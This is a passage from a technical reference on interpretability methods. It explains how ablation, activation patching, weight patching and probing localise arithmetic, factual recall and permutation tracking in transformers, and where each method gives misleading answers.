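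The evidence for the MLP comes from zero ablation. The resulting errors take exactly the form expected from a missing carry, so here the method can distinguish a missing step from general damage, which it usually can't. With the last MLP removed, averaged over six runs, digits that needed no carry were still right at least 89 percent of the time. In problems where only the tens column overflows, the hundreds digit was right just 14 percent of the time and too low by exactly one the other 86 percent. For 162 + 175, such a model would usually answer 237 instead of 337.

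Removing one attention head in the second layer instead left digits that needed a carry correct, but made many of the other digits too high by one. In problems with no carries, the tens digit was right 31 percent of the time and one too high the other 69 percent. This fits a head that determines where a carry belongs and an MLP that applies it.

Even in this MLP, only some of the neurons handle the carry. In one model, Kruthoff picked out about 86 of the 128 neurons because they were more active on problems with a carry. Removing only these made the model fail on every digit that needed a carry and on no others. When the MLP had 1,024 neurons, removing all of it damaged all kinds of sums in most runs, though a group of about 650 neurons still handled the carry. A researcher who had only ablated whole MLPs might have concluded that the wider models work differently.

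The arrangement also varied between models. In one run with less training data, the first layer's attention already moved the information about the neighbouring column. In three-layer models, heads in both the second and third layers seemed to be involved in determining whether to carry, while the last MLP still added the one.

### Neuron swaps in large language models

The work is not so neatly divided in language models with billions of parameters. Kruthoff found similar attention patterns in three 7-billion-parameter models, and removing two heads from Llemma 7B cut its accuracy on four-digit sums from 87 to 30 percent. But other ways of adding would need heads that fetch digits just as much, and Kruthoff calls the evidence only suggestive.

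*Modular Arithmetic*, the 2025 study that swapped digit neurons to look for carries, first found the layers where the operands reach the last token. It swapped the output of one block at a time at that token, between prompts that differed in a single operand. In Llama 3 8B, attention brings in the second number in layer 15 and the first in layer 16. MLPs before layer 16 can't be combining the two numbers at that position, so this experiment rules out almost half the model's MLPs with little compute.

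The study then scored every later neuron on how well its activity distinguishes the possible digit sums in one column. The high scorers for each column formed that column's set. To test a set, the study swapped its neurons' activations in layers 15 to 24 between problems without carries. With 347 + 231 = 578 as the base problem and 261 + 512 = 773 as the source, swapping the units set should give 573.

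The table shows the percentage of 200 addition problems in which the swap changed the targeted digit to the source's digit and left the other two unchanged.

| Targeted digit | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Olmo 2 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Units | 51 | 24 | 44 |
| Tens | 33 | 15 | 54 |
| Hundreds | 68.5 | 33.5 | 51.5 |

These models output a three-digit answer as one token, which makes it hard to change one digit and keep the others. Doing so is therefore good evidence that the columns are partly separate. The rates are probably somewhat optimistic, because the study reports them at the cut-off score that worked best for each set.

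The result localises the computation only broadly. In Llama 3 8B, about 60 percent of the MLP neurons per layer belonged to one of the digit sets, and the swaps covered nine or ten layers, so the study doesn't show that any one MLP adds the units. It also doesn't establish how the neurons add, since some of them respond to simple properties such as whether the result is even.

The result also depends on tokenisation. Gemma 2 9B writes one digit at a time, and its operands don't reach the last token until layer 28. The study found a large hundreds set, a tens set mostly confined to layers 28 to 31, and no units set. This makes sense because the model only has to produce the hundreds digit next, though it may need the tens column to check for a carry.

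### The same task in a different place

Smithline and Mascioli (2026), in *Sparsity Moves Computation*, changed the MLP's design and kept the task the same. They trained one-layer transformers to add 7 to numbers of up to three digits, writing the units first. Some versions had an ordinary MLP and others a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to one of four smaller MLPs. Every version in this table solved the task perfectly. They then set the MLP's output to zero and counted how many output digits were still right, averaged over five runs:

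| MLP design | Digits right without the MLP (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary, 256 neurons | 11.9 |
| Ordinary, 64 neurons | 23.7 |
| Four experts of 64 neurons, one used per token | 44.3 |
| The same, with a router frozen at random | 49.1 |

When each token can use fewer neurons, attention does more of the computation. Splitting the neurons among experts adds to this effect, and whether the router learns makes no clear difference. Letting each token use two experts instead of one brought the figure down to 18.7 percent. The expert MLPs were capable of the task, since they learned it perfectly when attention stayed frozen at its random starting values, so the difference came from how training divided the computation between attention and the MLPs.

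Attention had taken over some of the arithmetic as well as copying digits. The 44.3 percent score doesn't establish this by itself, because more than half of the output digits in this task require no addition, so a model that only copied digits could reach it. But attention alone got between 38 and 56 percent right at every position, including the units digit, which always requires adding 7. Attention's linear maps can add a fixed 7 to a digit because that is a simple lookup. Adding two varying numbers modulo 113 takes more than a simple lookup, and on that task the experts version kept only 7.5 percent without its MLP, against 1.3 percent for the ordinary one.

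So "the MLP does the carrying" can be true of one trained network and largely false of another that gives the same answers. Anyone making the claim needs to name the model and ideally cover several training runs, because in one of Kruthoff's runs a step moved to another layer with no change in design. Smithline and Mascioli don't claim that the shift would be the same size in large language models, where work can also move between layers.

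Changing an MLP's design can also make a mechanism harder to find without moving it. In a gated MLP, the hidden layer multiplies two sets of values. Smithline and Mascioli measured how much of each neuron's variation came from its strongest frequency on addition modulo 113. The average share was 0.34 in ordinary MLPs and 0.17 in gated ones, although both solved the task. Principal component analysis (a method for finding the main directions of variation) showed that the waves were still present in combinations of neurons. Many current language models have gated MLPs, so checking their neurons one at a time could easily miss an MLP that adds by angles.

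## When the work is spread over many layers

In the small models that add modulo 59, experiments could isolate what one MLP did. Early research on how language models recall facts similarly held that the middle MLPs store the facts. Later work has complicated that account and shown several ways a search for the responsible layer can give a clear but misleading answer.

### Facts and the layers where editing works

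In 2022, Meng and colleagues used the noise-based patching described earlier to trace factual recall in GPT-2 XL to its early-to-middle MLPs. Their editing method, ROME, changes a fact by rewriting the weights of one MLP, so the choice of layer matters. In 2023, Hase and colleagues found that the traced layer did not reliably predict where edits work best. According to *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026), follow-up work on other models found the same.

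Newer results are mixed. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares tracing with editing in two models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. In LLaDA, tracing scores and editing success had a correlation of 0.98 across layers. In Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits kept working beyond the layers that tracing picked out. Gradient estimates and MLP ablation agreed with tracing in both models, so the tracing method probably didn't cause the gap in Dream. Edits may work in many places even if recall happens in only one.

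The traced layer can also depend on the wording of the prompt. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced "Paris" to layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", to layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and to layer 20 for a third wording. These are single examples, but it is easy to trace several rewordings of each fact and report the spread. The form of the knowledge matters too. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) traced formulas and descriptions of a rule to layers 2 to 4 of GPT-J-6B, and specific instances to layers 13 to 15.

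### Several routes to one fact

In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) asked which layers must process a name before the model can recall a fact about it. They used 2,000 prompts per model, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", and intervened only at the name's tokens.

1. **Find the end of the path.** Copy the name's vector after some layer into every later layer, so that no further processing of the name takes place. The path ends at the earliest layer for which the model still answers "German".
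2. **Skip as many layers as possible.** Feed the name's starting vector directly into a later layer, and fill the skipped layers with activations from the same prompt about Bill Gates. If the answer changes to "English", the jump was too long. Keep the longest jump that preserves "German", then repeat from there until the path is complete.
3. **Look for an alternative.** Run the search again without the end point from step 1, so that the path can finish at any layer.

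| | Llama 3.1 8B, first path | Llama 3.1 8B, alternative | Qwen3 8B, first path | Qwen3 8B, alternative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average layer where the path ends | 4.6 | 13.9 | 8.0 | 18.1 |
| Average length, counting the starting vector | 5.9 | 9.5 | 8.0 | 10.5 |

The paths can be non-contiguous, with skipped layers between the ones the model needs. In Qwen, 79 percent of first paths skipped at least one layer, but only 33 percent did in Llama, where the average path skipped 0.7 layers. So Llama usually needed an unbroken run of its first few layers. In both models, the great majority of facts needed more than one layer, so it is a mistake to name a single layer as the place where the model retrieves a fact.

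The final vector was often not enough either. When Hochman and colleagues gave it to the layers after the end of the path, and gave all earlier layers Bill Gates's activations, Llama failed on 44.5 percent of its first paths and Qwen on 56 percent. Later tokens evidently read the name at several layers.

The search found an alternative path for 80 percent of facts in Llama and 83 percent in Qwen. For about a third of prompts, the early steps of the first path also worked with the later steps of the alternative. The model can therefore reach these facts in more than one way, but Hochman and colleagues acknowledge that it may not use these paths without intervention. A long jump gives a layer a vector from a much earlier stage, which never happens in an ordinary run. The depth of the alternatives also depends on what the skipped layers receive. Giving those layers the latest vector on the path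 instead of Bill Gates's activations moved the average end point in Llama from layer 13.9 to 17.7.

Hochman and colleagues hypothesize that an edit succeeds wherever it changes a necessary step, which would explain why the best layer to edit may not be the one that tracing identifies.

To test whether two layers are redundant, a researcher can remove each one separately and then both together. Redundant layers behave like the OR gate used in addition, so only removing both destroys the answer. If the layers carry out successive steps, removing either one destroys it.

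### When later layers make up for an ablation

Removing a component can change what the later ones do. Researchers call this self-repair when the change makes up for some of the damage. Suppose component A adds 3 to the logit of the right answer. A later component B can hide most of that contribution in two ways:

| What B does | Logit with A | Logit without A | Drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Backup: adds 2 only when A's signal is missing | 3 + 0 = 3 | 0 + 2 = 2 | 1 |
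| Counterweight: subtracts two thirds of A's signal | 3 − 2 = 1 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 1 |

In both cases, ablating A shows an effect of 1, although A contributes 3 directly. Applying direct logit attribution to every later component, with and without A, shows why: in both cases, B's contribution rises by 2 when A is ablated.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, ran this test on every layer of a 32-layer Chinchilla model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,209 factual prompts. In one example, ablating the attention block in layer 18 made the attention block in layer 20 contribute more. They named this the Hydra effect. For ablations in the middle layers, later components restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. By layer 23, almost all of the compensation came from MLPs. These MLPs normally lower the score of the leading answer, and they lowered it less once attention stopped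 promoting it. The model was trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so dropout can't be the only cause of self-repair.

A mismatch between components' direct contributions and their ablation effects can be a warning sign of self-repair, but ordinary indirect effects can also produce one. Only the before-and-after measurement distinguishes the two causes. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) found such a mismatch in two reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during its training. The average rank correlations between direct contributions and patching effects were −0.26 and −0.03, so a component's direct contribution was no guide to its patching effect.

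Halving A's output can distinguish a backup from a counterweight, whereas removing A completely raises B's contribution by 2 in both cases. After the halving, a backup that responds only to a missing signal would stay at 0, while the counterweight would go from −2 to −1. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, made this kind of graded change in four models that judged statements true or false. In each model, they adjusted one or two neurons that carry just over half of the preference for the right verdict, moving them from their normal value to their value for the opposite statement.

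Of 81 later units (neurons and similar directions), 68 responded reliably, and their contributions changed roughly linearly. Lines fitted to three settings predicted the contributions at two others with a median error of 9 percent of each unit's range. Of the 68 units, 52 counteracted the signal and 16 passed it on.

Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair has a single explanation, a response built into the network before any ablation. That conclusion seems too strong. They chose units whose output weights favour or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the high share of counterweights may not be typical. Three of the ten attention heads they could test in GPT-2 small didn't follow the pattern.

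*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) found that as ten retrieval heads in Pythia-410M were removed one at a time, backup heads contributed more, and heads that normally suppress the answer almost stopped doing so. Cutting only the direct input from the retrieval heads to selected backup heads didn't trigger the backup response, so testing just that connection would have missed it.

Normalisation can also look like self-repair, because it can scale up what remains after an ablation. Ahmad and colleagues attributed at most 4.5 percent of the responses they checked to this effect. Holding the normalisation factor fixed, as in direct logit attribution, removes the effect from the measurement.

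Some cancellation happens without ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the directions of the vectors that neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, the average cosine similarity was about −0.2, which means each layer partly reverses the one before it. When they changed the strength of one layer's output, the next layer adjusted its reversal to match.

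In Llama 3.1 8B, numbers were among the tokens with the most reversals, so reversals could affect work on arithmetic. Direct logit attribution counts everything a layer writes, including the part that the next layer removes. GPT-2 did not show this pattern of reversals, so habits formed on GPT-2 may not carry over to newer models. Measuring the cosine similarities takes one ordinary run per prompt.

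### The component that passes a signal on

A restoring patch can also single out a component that only forwards a value, such as a head that copies an already computed carry to the "=" token. A probe at the position the head reads from would show that the carry was already there.

Weight patching looks for the source in the parameters instead. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, start with a base model and a version of it with further training in following instructions. They give both models the same prompt, copy one component's weights from the trained version into the base model, and calculate

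E(c) = (F(base with c's trained weights) − F(base)) / (F(trained) − F(base))

F measures how closely the residual stream at a chosen layer aligns with a direction associated with following the instruction. A source can score high because its own weights create the signal, while a relay should score low because the layers before it still have their base weights and produce no signal for it to forward.

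For the instruction to write in capital letters, activation patching in Llama-3.2-3B picked out mostly heads in the middle layers, while weight patching picked out mostly MLP neurons in early layers. Ablating a few of the heads badly damaged the behaviour, but copying their weights into the base model restored little of it. Ablating the early neurons also damaged the behaviour, but copying their weights restored much more. This gives a test for a relay. Ablating it damages the behaviour in the trained model, but copying its weights alone into the base model can't restore the behaviour.

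Sun and colleagues also traced back from the 20 heads that ranked highest in activation patching to the neurons that feed them. Across six instructions and three model sizes, weight patching had directly found about 35 percent of these neurons. This supports the idea that the neurons feed the heads, though some overlap is expected because both scores depend on how much training changed each weight.

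Weight patching needs a suitable pair of models. For the carry, these could be two checkpoints from the same training run, from before and after the model learned to carry. The method cannot locate an ability that both models already have. It can also miss a source that works only in combination with others, and Sun and colleagues found that the early neurons act collectively, with no single neuron accounting for the behaviour.

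Testing every neuron exactly took about 25 hours for the 3-billion-parameter model, while a gradient estimate took six seconds. The top 1,000 neurons from the two methods overlapped by 80 percent in that model, but by only 49 percent in the 13-billion-parameter one.

### States the model never reaches

An intervention can show how a model normally works only if the patched state resembles one the model could reach by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han et al., 2025) shows how easily this condition fails. Suppose a model's natural states fill a disc of radius 1 centred at the origin. The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc. Swapping individual neurons or directions mixes states in this way. Even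 a whole vector from a real run may combine with the vectors at other positions in a way that doesn't occur naturally.

Many such departures are harmless, because the later layers ignore the directions involved. Others produce the expected answer by a route that the model never normally uses. In an example from Grant and colleagues, a small network answers A if any of its three ReLU neurons is active, and B otherwise. One neuron computes x_1 + x_2 − x_3 − x_4:

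| Class | Natural inputs | Neuron's value before ReLU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 and 0 |
| B | (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) | −1 and −2 |

This neuron is never active on a natural input. A common intervention is to add the average difference between the classes, here (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first B input gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The neuron's value is now 0.5, the other two neurons are inactive, and the network outputs A. That output comes entirely from a neuron that plays no part in recognising a real A, even though the experiment appears to have succeeded.

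Grant and colleagues suggest moving the patched state to the nearest weighted average of natural A states and checking whether the effect remains. In this example it doesn't, but the nearest such state is the midpoint of the two A inputs, which the network also classifies as B. A failed check is therefore a reason to doubt the original effect, but doesn't prove it was false.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models to compare possible tests. The pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt but could become active after an intervention. Liu and Chen switched the pathways off to see which successful interventions had relied on them.

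The distance from a patched vector to the nearest natural one poorly predicted whether a patch's success was genuine. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", it did worse than chance in all four models, because the false successes tended to lie closer to natural states than the genuine ones.

Liu and Chen's test examines the later layers instead. It restricts each neuron there to the range it has in natural runs with the same answer, and measures how much of the preference for that answer disappears. Suppose a patch produces a logit difference of 4, the restriction reduces it to 1, and a typical natural difference is also 4. The score is then (4 − 1) / 4 = 0.75, which is a strong sign that the patch worked through unusual activity.

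On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the test's accuracy was 0.82 to 1.00 when the hidden pathway pushed individual neurons outside their normal range. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, accuracy fell to 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models. A patch can therefore activate a hidden pathway even if the test gives it a low score.

Detectable false successes seem rare in ordinary models, with one exception. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 percent of successful interventions relied on out-of-range activity. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30 percent relied on it in a subject–verb agreement task, with a version of distributed alignment search that had to avoid the directions carrying the genuine signal. Ordinary distributed alignment search also readily found the planted pathways. When those pathways were detectable, 81 to 100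 percent of its successes on the pronoun task depended mainly on them. The check therefore matters most for methods that optimise an intervention until it gives the desired answer.

A simpler control is to make a similar disturbance at other positions. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) did this in Gemma 3 and found that disturbances of comparable size had the effect only when made at one particular position. This makes general damage to the model an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out a hidden pathway that starts from that position.

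### Sensitivity, causal effect and repair

Even when the measurements are sound, the question of which layer is responsible can have more than one answer. Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, studied five models that gave wrong answers after typos and similar errors in the prompt. They measured three things at each layer:

- **Sensitivity:** how far the vectors for the corrupted prompt differ from those for the clean one.
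- **Causal effect:** how often restoring the clean vectors at that layer corrects the answer.
- **Repair:** how much accuracy improves when a small set of trainable weights, called an adapter, is added around that layer. This has nothing to do with self-repair.

The three measures peaked at different layers. In Llama 3, restoring the clean vectors worked best at layer 1, but the difference between clean and corrupted vectors kept growing towards the output. Across layers, the correlation between sensitivity and causal effect was between −0.72 and −0.88 in Llama 3 and Phi-3.5.

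These correlations are less certain than they look. Neighbouring layers are so similar that each model provides only about three to five independent data points. The result for Phi-3.5 is also puzzling, because its vectors differ most in the early layers, where restoring them also works best. The causal effect should also decline somewhat with depth, because a patch at layer 1 corrects the input to every later layer, while a late patch leaves most of the earlier processing of the typo in place.

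Labiosa and colleagues ran two checks that any patching study could adopt. They first restored the clean vectors at every layer at once, which should bring back the clean answer by construction. This corrected 100 percent of failures in Phi-3.5 and 90 percent in Llama 3, but only 60 percent in Gemma-2-9B and 67 percent in Qwen2.5-7B. Such a shortfall points to a problem in the procedure, so they treated the results for those models as exploratory. They also patched in random vectors, which corrected 20.5 percent of failures in Qwen2.5-14B, so a single-layer patch has to do clearly better than that to count as evidence.

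On maths word problems, adapters did the most harm in the layers identified by the other measurements, in every model that allowed a fair comparison. An adapter in an early layer changes the input to all the layers after it, even on clean prompts that the model already handled well. Adapters were safest in the deepest layers, but even there the gains over using no adapter were small. The pattern was much weaker on multiple-choice questions. As with editing facts, researchers have to try a repair at several layers to find out where it works.

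## Predicting layer patterns from candidate algorithms: tracking permutations

In the experiments so far, researchers started with a component and tried to find out what it does. They can also start with several algorithms the model might be using, work out the pattern of probing and patching results each would produce across the layers, called its signature, and then test which signature the model shows. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) applies this approach to transformers that track the order of shuffled objects.

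### Shuffles and their parity

The model reads a list of permutations, called actions, and has to give the order of the objects after each one. The action 42315, for example, moves the first object to fourth place and the fourth to first, and leaves the others where they are. Applying 42315 and then 12534 to ABCDE gives DBCAE and then DBAEC. The single permutation 32514 has the same overall effect. This running product is the state that the model must output:

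s_t = a_1 a_2 … a_t

The order of the actions matters, since applying the same two in reverse order gives EBDAC. Li and colleagues used three objects, which have six possible arrangements (a group called S3), and five objects, which have 120 (S5). Many other tracking problems, such as evaluating a Boolean expression, reduce to the version with five objects.

Every permutation is a series of swaps of two objects, and its parity is whether the number of swaps is even or odd. 42315 is one swap, so it is odd, while 12534 takes two and is even. Half of all permutations are odd. The parity of the state is

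parity(s_t) = (number of odd actions so far) mod 2

This is much easier to compute than the state, because it takes only a count, and the count is the same in any order.

### Four candidate algorithms

Let h_(t,l) be the vector at position t after layer l. In each algorithm it starts out holding the action a_t.

The **sequential** algorithm applies one more action in each layer. Layer l takes the state from position l and combines it with the next action:

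h_(l+1, l) = h_(l, l−1) · a_(l+1) = s_(l+1)

After layer l, the model has the states for the first l + 1 actions, so 100 actions take 99 layers.

The **parallel** algorithm computes every state in a fixed number of layers, however long the sequence:

h_(t,l) = s_t for every t, once l reaches some fixed layer

This is possible with three objects. Each of the six permutations is a rotation by 0, 1 or 2 places, with or without a swap, and a swap reverses the direction of later rotations. The model can therefore count the swaps before each action, then add up the rotations modulo 3, subtracting any that follow an odd number of swaps. There is probably no such method for five objects.

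The **associative** algorithm relies on the fact that grouping doesn't matter: a_1a_2a_3a_4 equals (a_1a_2)(a_3a_4). Each layer joins two neighbouring blocks:

h_(t,l) = h_(t−2^(l−1), l−1) · h_(t, l−1)

If the position t − 2^(l−1) doesn't exist, the vector already covers everything from the start and stays as it is. For example, position 8 holds a_7a_8 after layer 1. In layer 2 it reads a_5a_6 from position 6, and in layer 3 it reads a_1a_2a_3a_4 from position 4, which completes the state. After layer l, a vector covers 2^l actions. Six layers cover 64 actions and seven cover 128, so 100 actions need seven layers.

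The **parity-associative** algorithm splits the state into its parity, ε, and the remaining information, κ, which Li and colleagues call the parity complement. It computes the parity in a few early layers by counting, and the complement by association:

ε_(t,l) = parity(s_t), from an early layer onward

κ_(t,l) = comp(κ_(t−2^(l−1), l−1), κ_(t, l−1))

Li and colleagues leave the function comp unspecified because different trained models seem to represent the complement differently. With three objects, the parity narrows six states to three, and the complement determines which of the three it is. Combining two complements also requires some knowledge of parity, because a first block with odd parity reverses the rotations in the second.

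### What each algorithm predicts

For the probing signature, the researcher trains a linear probe at each layer to read s_t from the vector at position t. When actions are random, a block missing even one action gives no information about the state, because every state remains equally likely. The probe should therefore stay at chance at each position until the state there is complete. The associative algorithm has finished 8 of 100 states after layer 3 and 64 after layer 6, while the sequential one has finished 4 and 7. Accuracy should rise exponentially with depth for the associative algorithm and linearly for the sequential one. For the parallel algorithm, it should reach 100 percent at a fixed layer.

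A second probe, which tests for parity, distinguishes the associative algorithm from the parity-associative one. State accuracy rises exponentially in both, but in the parity-associative algorithm the parity of every state becomes readable at one early layer.

For patching, Li and colleagues used contrast pairs that differ only in the first action. They restored the clean activations at positions 1 to k together and measured how far the output moved back to the clean answer. Restoring every position always brings back the clean answer, so the informative number is the shortest prefix that does so. The idealised algorithms predict these prefix lengths for eight actions, if the parallel algorithm and the parity count each take only layer 1:

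| Restored after layer | Sequential | Parallel | Associative | Parity-associative, same parity | Parity-associative, opposite parity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (start) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 3 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

In the associative algorithm, for example, after layer 2 the first action can affect the final answer only through position 4, which holds the product of the first four actions, so restoring positions 1 to 3 after that layer does not change the answer.

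The last two columns differ because, once the final position has received the parity of the corrupted sequence, restoring earlier positions can correct the complement but not the parity. If the clean and corrupted answers have the same parity, the parity is already correct, and the pattern looks like that of the associative algorithm.

### Two clusters of trained models

Li and colleagues generated one million sequences of 100 random actions for each number of objects, and used 90 percent for training and the rest for analysis. At each position, they trained the models to predict the state after all the actions so far. Most of the models began as Pythia-160M, a 12-layer language model already trained on ordinary text. Others were GPT-2 and Pythia models of several sizes, with or without earlier training.

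The sequential algorithm was an unlikely candidate from the start. It covers only 13 actions in 12 layers, yet the models handled sequences of about 100. Each layer could apply several actions at once, but handling 100 would take about nine per layer, and a lookup table for nine actions has about 10 million entries even with three objects.

With both three and five objects, the trained models fell into two clusters, one matching the associative signature and the other the parity-associative signature. The two methods always agreed on a model's cluster. Sometimes models in different clusters differed only in the order of their training data. No model showed the parallel signature. Theory would suggest this result for five objects, but it is more informative for three, because a parallel solution exists and training did not produce it.

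Several other observations fit the same division:

- **Attention:** parity-associative models had early heads that attended mainly to odd actions, as a head that counts them should. Li and colleagues scored each head by the share of sequence lengths at which it gave odd actions significantly more attention. The best heads scored 90 percent with three objects and 84 percent with five, while no head in the associative models they scored got above 6 percent.
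- **Length:** in both kinds of model, accuracy was nearly perfect up to some length and then fell steeply. In associative models, parity and state failed at the same length. In parity-associative models, parity stayed correct on longer sequences than the state did.
- **Training:** associative models learned parity and state together. Parity-associative models first learned the parity for all 100 positions and only then the states.

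The associative models generally handled longer sequences. In one experiment, Li and colleagues trained five GPT-2 models on the first 10 actions, then on 25, 50 and 100. After training on 25 actions, all five were perfect at that length, but only the two associative models could already extend to 50.

### Splitting the pairs by parity

In a parity-associative model, the patching plot has a region where restoring a prefix recovers about half of the effect, averaged over all contrast pairs. The vector might hold half of what the model needs on every pair, or everything on some pairs and nothing useful on others.

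Suppose the clean answer is the even permutation 231 and the corrupted answer is the odd permutation 132. In one model's representation, the complement groups 231 with 321, and 312 with 132. Restoring a long enough prefix after the parity count brings back the clean complement, the pair 231 and 321, but leaves the parity odd, so an idealised model would answer 321, which is neither the clean nor the corrupted answer. The logit difference between 231 and 132 would be near zero, so the normalised effect would be about 0.5.

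Li and colleagues therefore plotted same-parity and opposite-parity pairs separately. In associative models the two plots looked alike. In parity-associative models, same-parity pairs gave the exponential pattern and opposite-parity pairs gave a roughly parallel one, and the partly restored answers had the wrong parity, as predicted. A researcher can check for any suspected shortcut in the same way, by grouping the contrast pairs according to whether the shortcut gives the same result for both prompts and comparing the two groups.

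Parity is a shortcut here because it narrows down the answer without tracking order. Parity alone leaves three possible states with three objects and 60 with five, so the model has to combine it with an associative computation of the rest. That computation seems to be the weaker part, because the model starts getting the full state wrong at shorter lengths than the parity. Li and colleagues suspect that the models do this part partly by heuristics or memorisation.

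### What determines which mechanism a model learns

Li and colleagues found that model size made little difference, while architecture and earlier training mattered a great deal:

| Model and earlier training | Mechanism learned |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-2, with or without ordinary pretraining | Roughly even split |
| Pythia, pretrained on ordinary text | Mostly associative |
| Pythia, no earlier training | Mostly parity-associative |
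| Either, first trained on sequences with predictable word statistics | Associative |
| Either, first trained to predict parity | Parity-associative |

Training on parity also changed which algorithm pretrained Pythia models learned. Without it, they tended to learn the associative algorithm. In a control, training first on random sequences had no effect, so extra training steps alone don't explain the changes.

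Li and colleagues sorted the models in these comparisons by how parity and state accuracy fell with length after 10,000 training steps, without running the full probing and patching analysis on each model. They took the sorting rule from models where they had done both, but the proportions are less certain than the existence of the two clusters.

### How few layers are enough

The associative algorithm comes from theoretical work by Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022). In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, they studied systems that have a finite number of states and move from one state to another with each input. They call a solution a shortcut if its depth grows more slowly than the length of the input. Unlike the shortcuts discussed elsewhere in this reference, such a solution can be correct on every input, so "shallow solution" is a clearer name.

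They proved that a shallow solution always exists, with depth proportional to the logarithm of the length. It combines transformations, as the associative algorithm does, without computing each state in turn. Parity needs only one layer, in which attention counts the odd inputs and the MLP reduces the count modulo 2. Solvable systems, a large class that includes permutations of three or four objects, need only a fixed number of layers. Permutations of five objects aren't in this class, and no fixed depth is enough for them at every length unless TC⁰ and NC¹, two classes of circuits that most theorists think are different, are the same.

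Making a network wider is a poor substitute for making it deeper. In *Sequential Group Composition*, Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) proved that for the two-layer networks they analysed, the width needed to learn such tasks perfectly grows exponentially with the number of actions, whereas deeper networks can combine neighbouring actions in pairs, so the number of layers they need grows only logarithmically.

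Proving that a shallow solution exists doesn't show that training will find it. Liu and colleagues trained transformers of up to 16 layers on 19 systems, and on each system the best of 20 runs exceeded 99 percent accuracy, though training was unstable. The learned solutions also failed in a way the theory predicts. An MLP that has learned which counts are even and which are odd may misclassify a count that was absent from its training data. Ordinary test data wouldn't reveal this, because a sequence of 100 random actions has about 50 odd ones and almost never 80. When Liu and colleagues changed the share of odd inputs, accuracy on parity fell. An exact shallow solution therefore becomes a shortcut in the ordinary sense when the model learns it only for common counts.

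The figure of seven layers for 100 actions assumes that each layer joins exactly two blocks. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) point out in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that it is unclear whether standard transformers can implement the construction by Liu and colleagues, which removes residual connections and uses special position encodings. Their own construction keeps the residual connections and needs 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers for n actions, or 33 for 100 actions. They also trained models on A5, the 60 even permutations of five objects, where parity doesn't help because it is always even. The depth required followed 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8, which is nearly five more layers each time the number of actions doubles, and about 16 layers for 100 actions.

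Other training runs gave different numbers on the same task. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, measured the longest stretch over which a model kept at least 90 percent accuracy:

| Layers | Actions covered if each layer joins two blocks | Actions tracked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 4 | about 8 |
| 4 | 16 | about 30 |
| 8 | 256 | about 110 |

The smaller models tracked more actions than pairwise joining allows, so if they use association, some layers must join more than two blocks. The 8-layer model tracked fewer actions than pairwise joining allows. A researcher can reasonably predict that coverage will grow exponentially with depth, but not that it will double in every layer.

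### Models that learn parity and stop

The parity-associative models learned parity first and the rest later. Zhang and Li (2026) show in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* that learning can also stop after the first stage. They trained four-layer transformers on sequences of 100 actions from many groups of permutations and similar operations. Beyond a short initial stretch of each sequence, the models usually identified a class of possible states and guessed within it, so their accuracy was one divided by the size of the class, or about 1/3 for three objects and 1/60 for five.

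For three, four or five objects, the class is the parity. For other groups, it is whatever the actions determine regardless of their order. In A4, the group of even permutations of four objects, each class contains four states. A model trained on A4 chose the right class 99.96 percent of the time and the right state 24.98 percent of the time. Shuffling the earlier actions barely changed the predictions of the models tested. Shuffling is a useful check because it needs no access to the model's activations and would greatly change the predictions of a model that tracks the full state.

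More training did not necessarily help. After five million updates on permutations of four objects, one model tracked the exact state for only nine actions. Later in the sequence, it still got the parity right more than 99 percent of the time but guessed among the 12 states with that parity. A constant-depth solution exists for this task, so the theoretical limit on fixed-depth models can't explain the failure, although four layers may be too few for the known constructions. Unlike parity, some partial solutions depend on the order of the actions. One model trained on odd permutations of four objects sorted the states into six classes, which can't be identified without knowing that order.

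He, Fan and colleagues found the same plateau with five objects. Of 30 four-layer models trained on sequences of 16 to 256 actions, 21 learned the parity and scored 1.5 to 2 percent, close to 1/60. Nearly all the others scored about 1/120, which is chance level. Because a test score of 1.7 percent looks like failure, a separate measure of parity is needed to show that the model has learned parity exactly.

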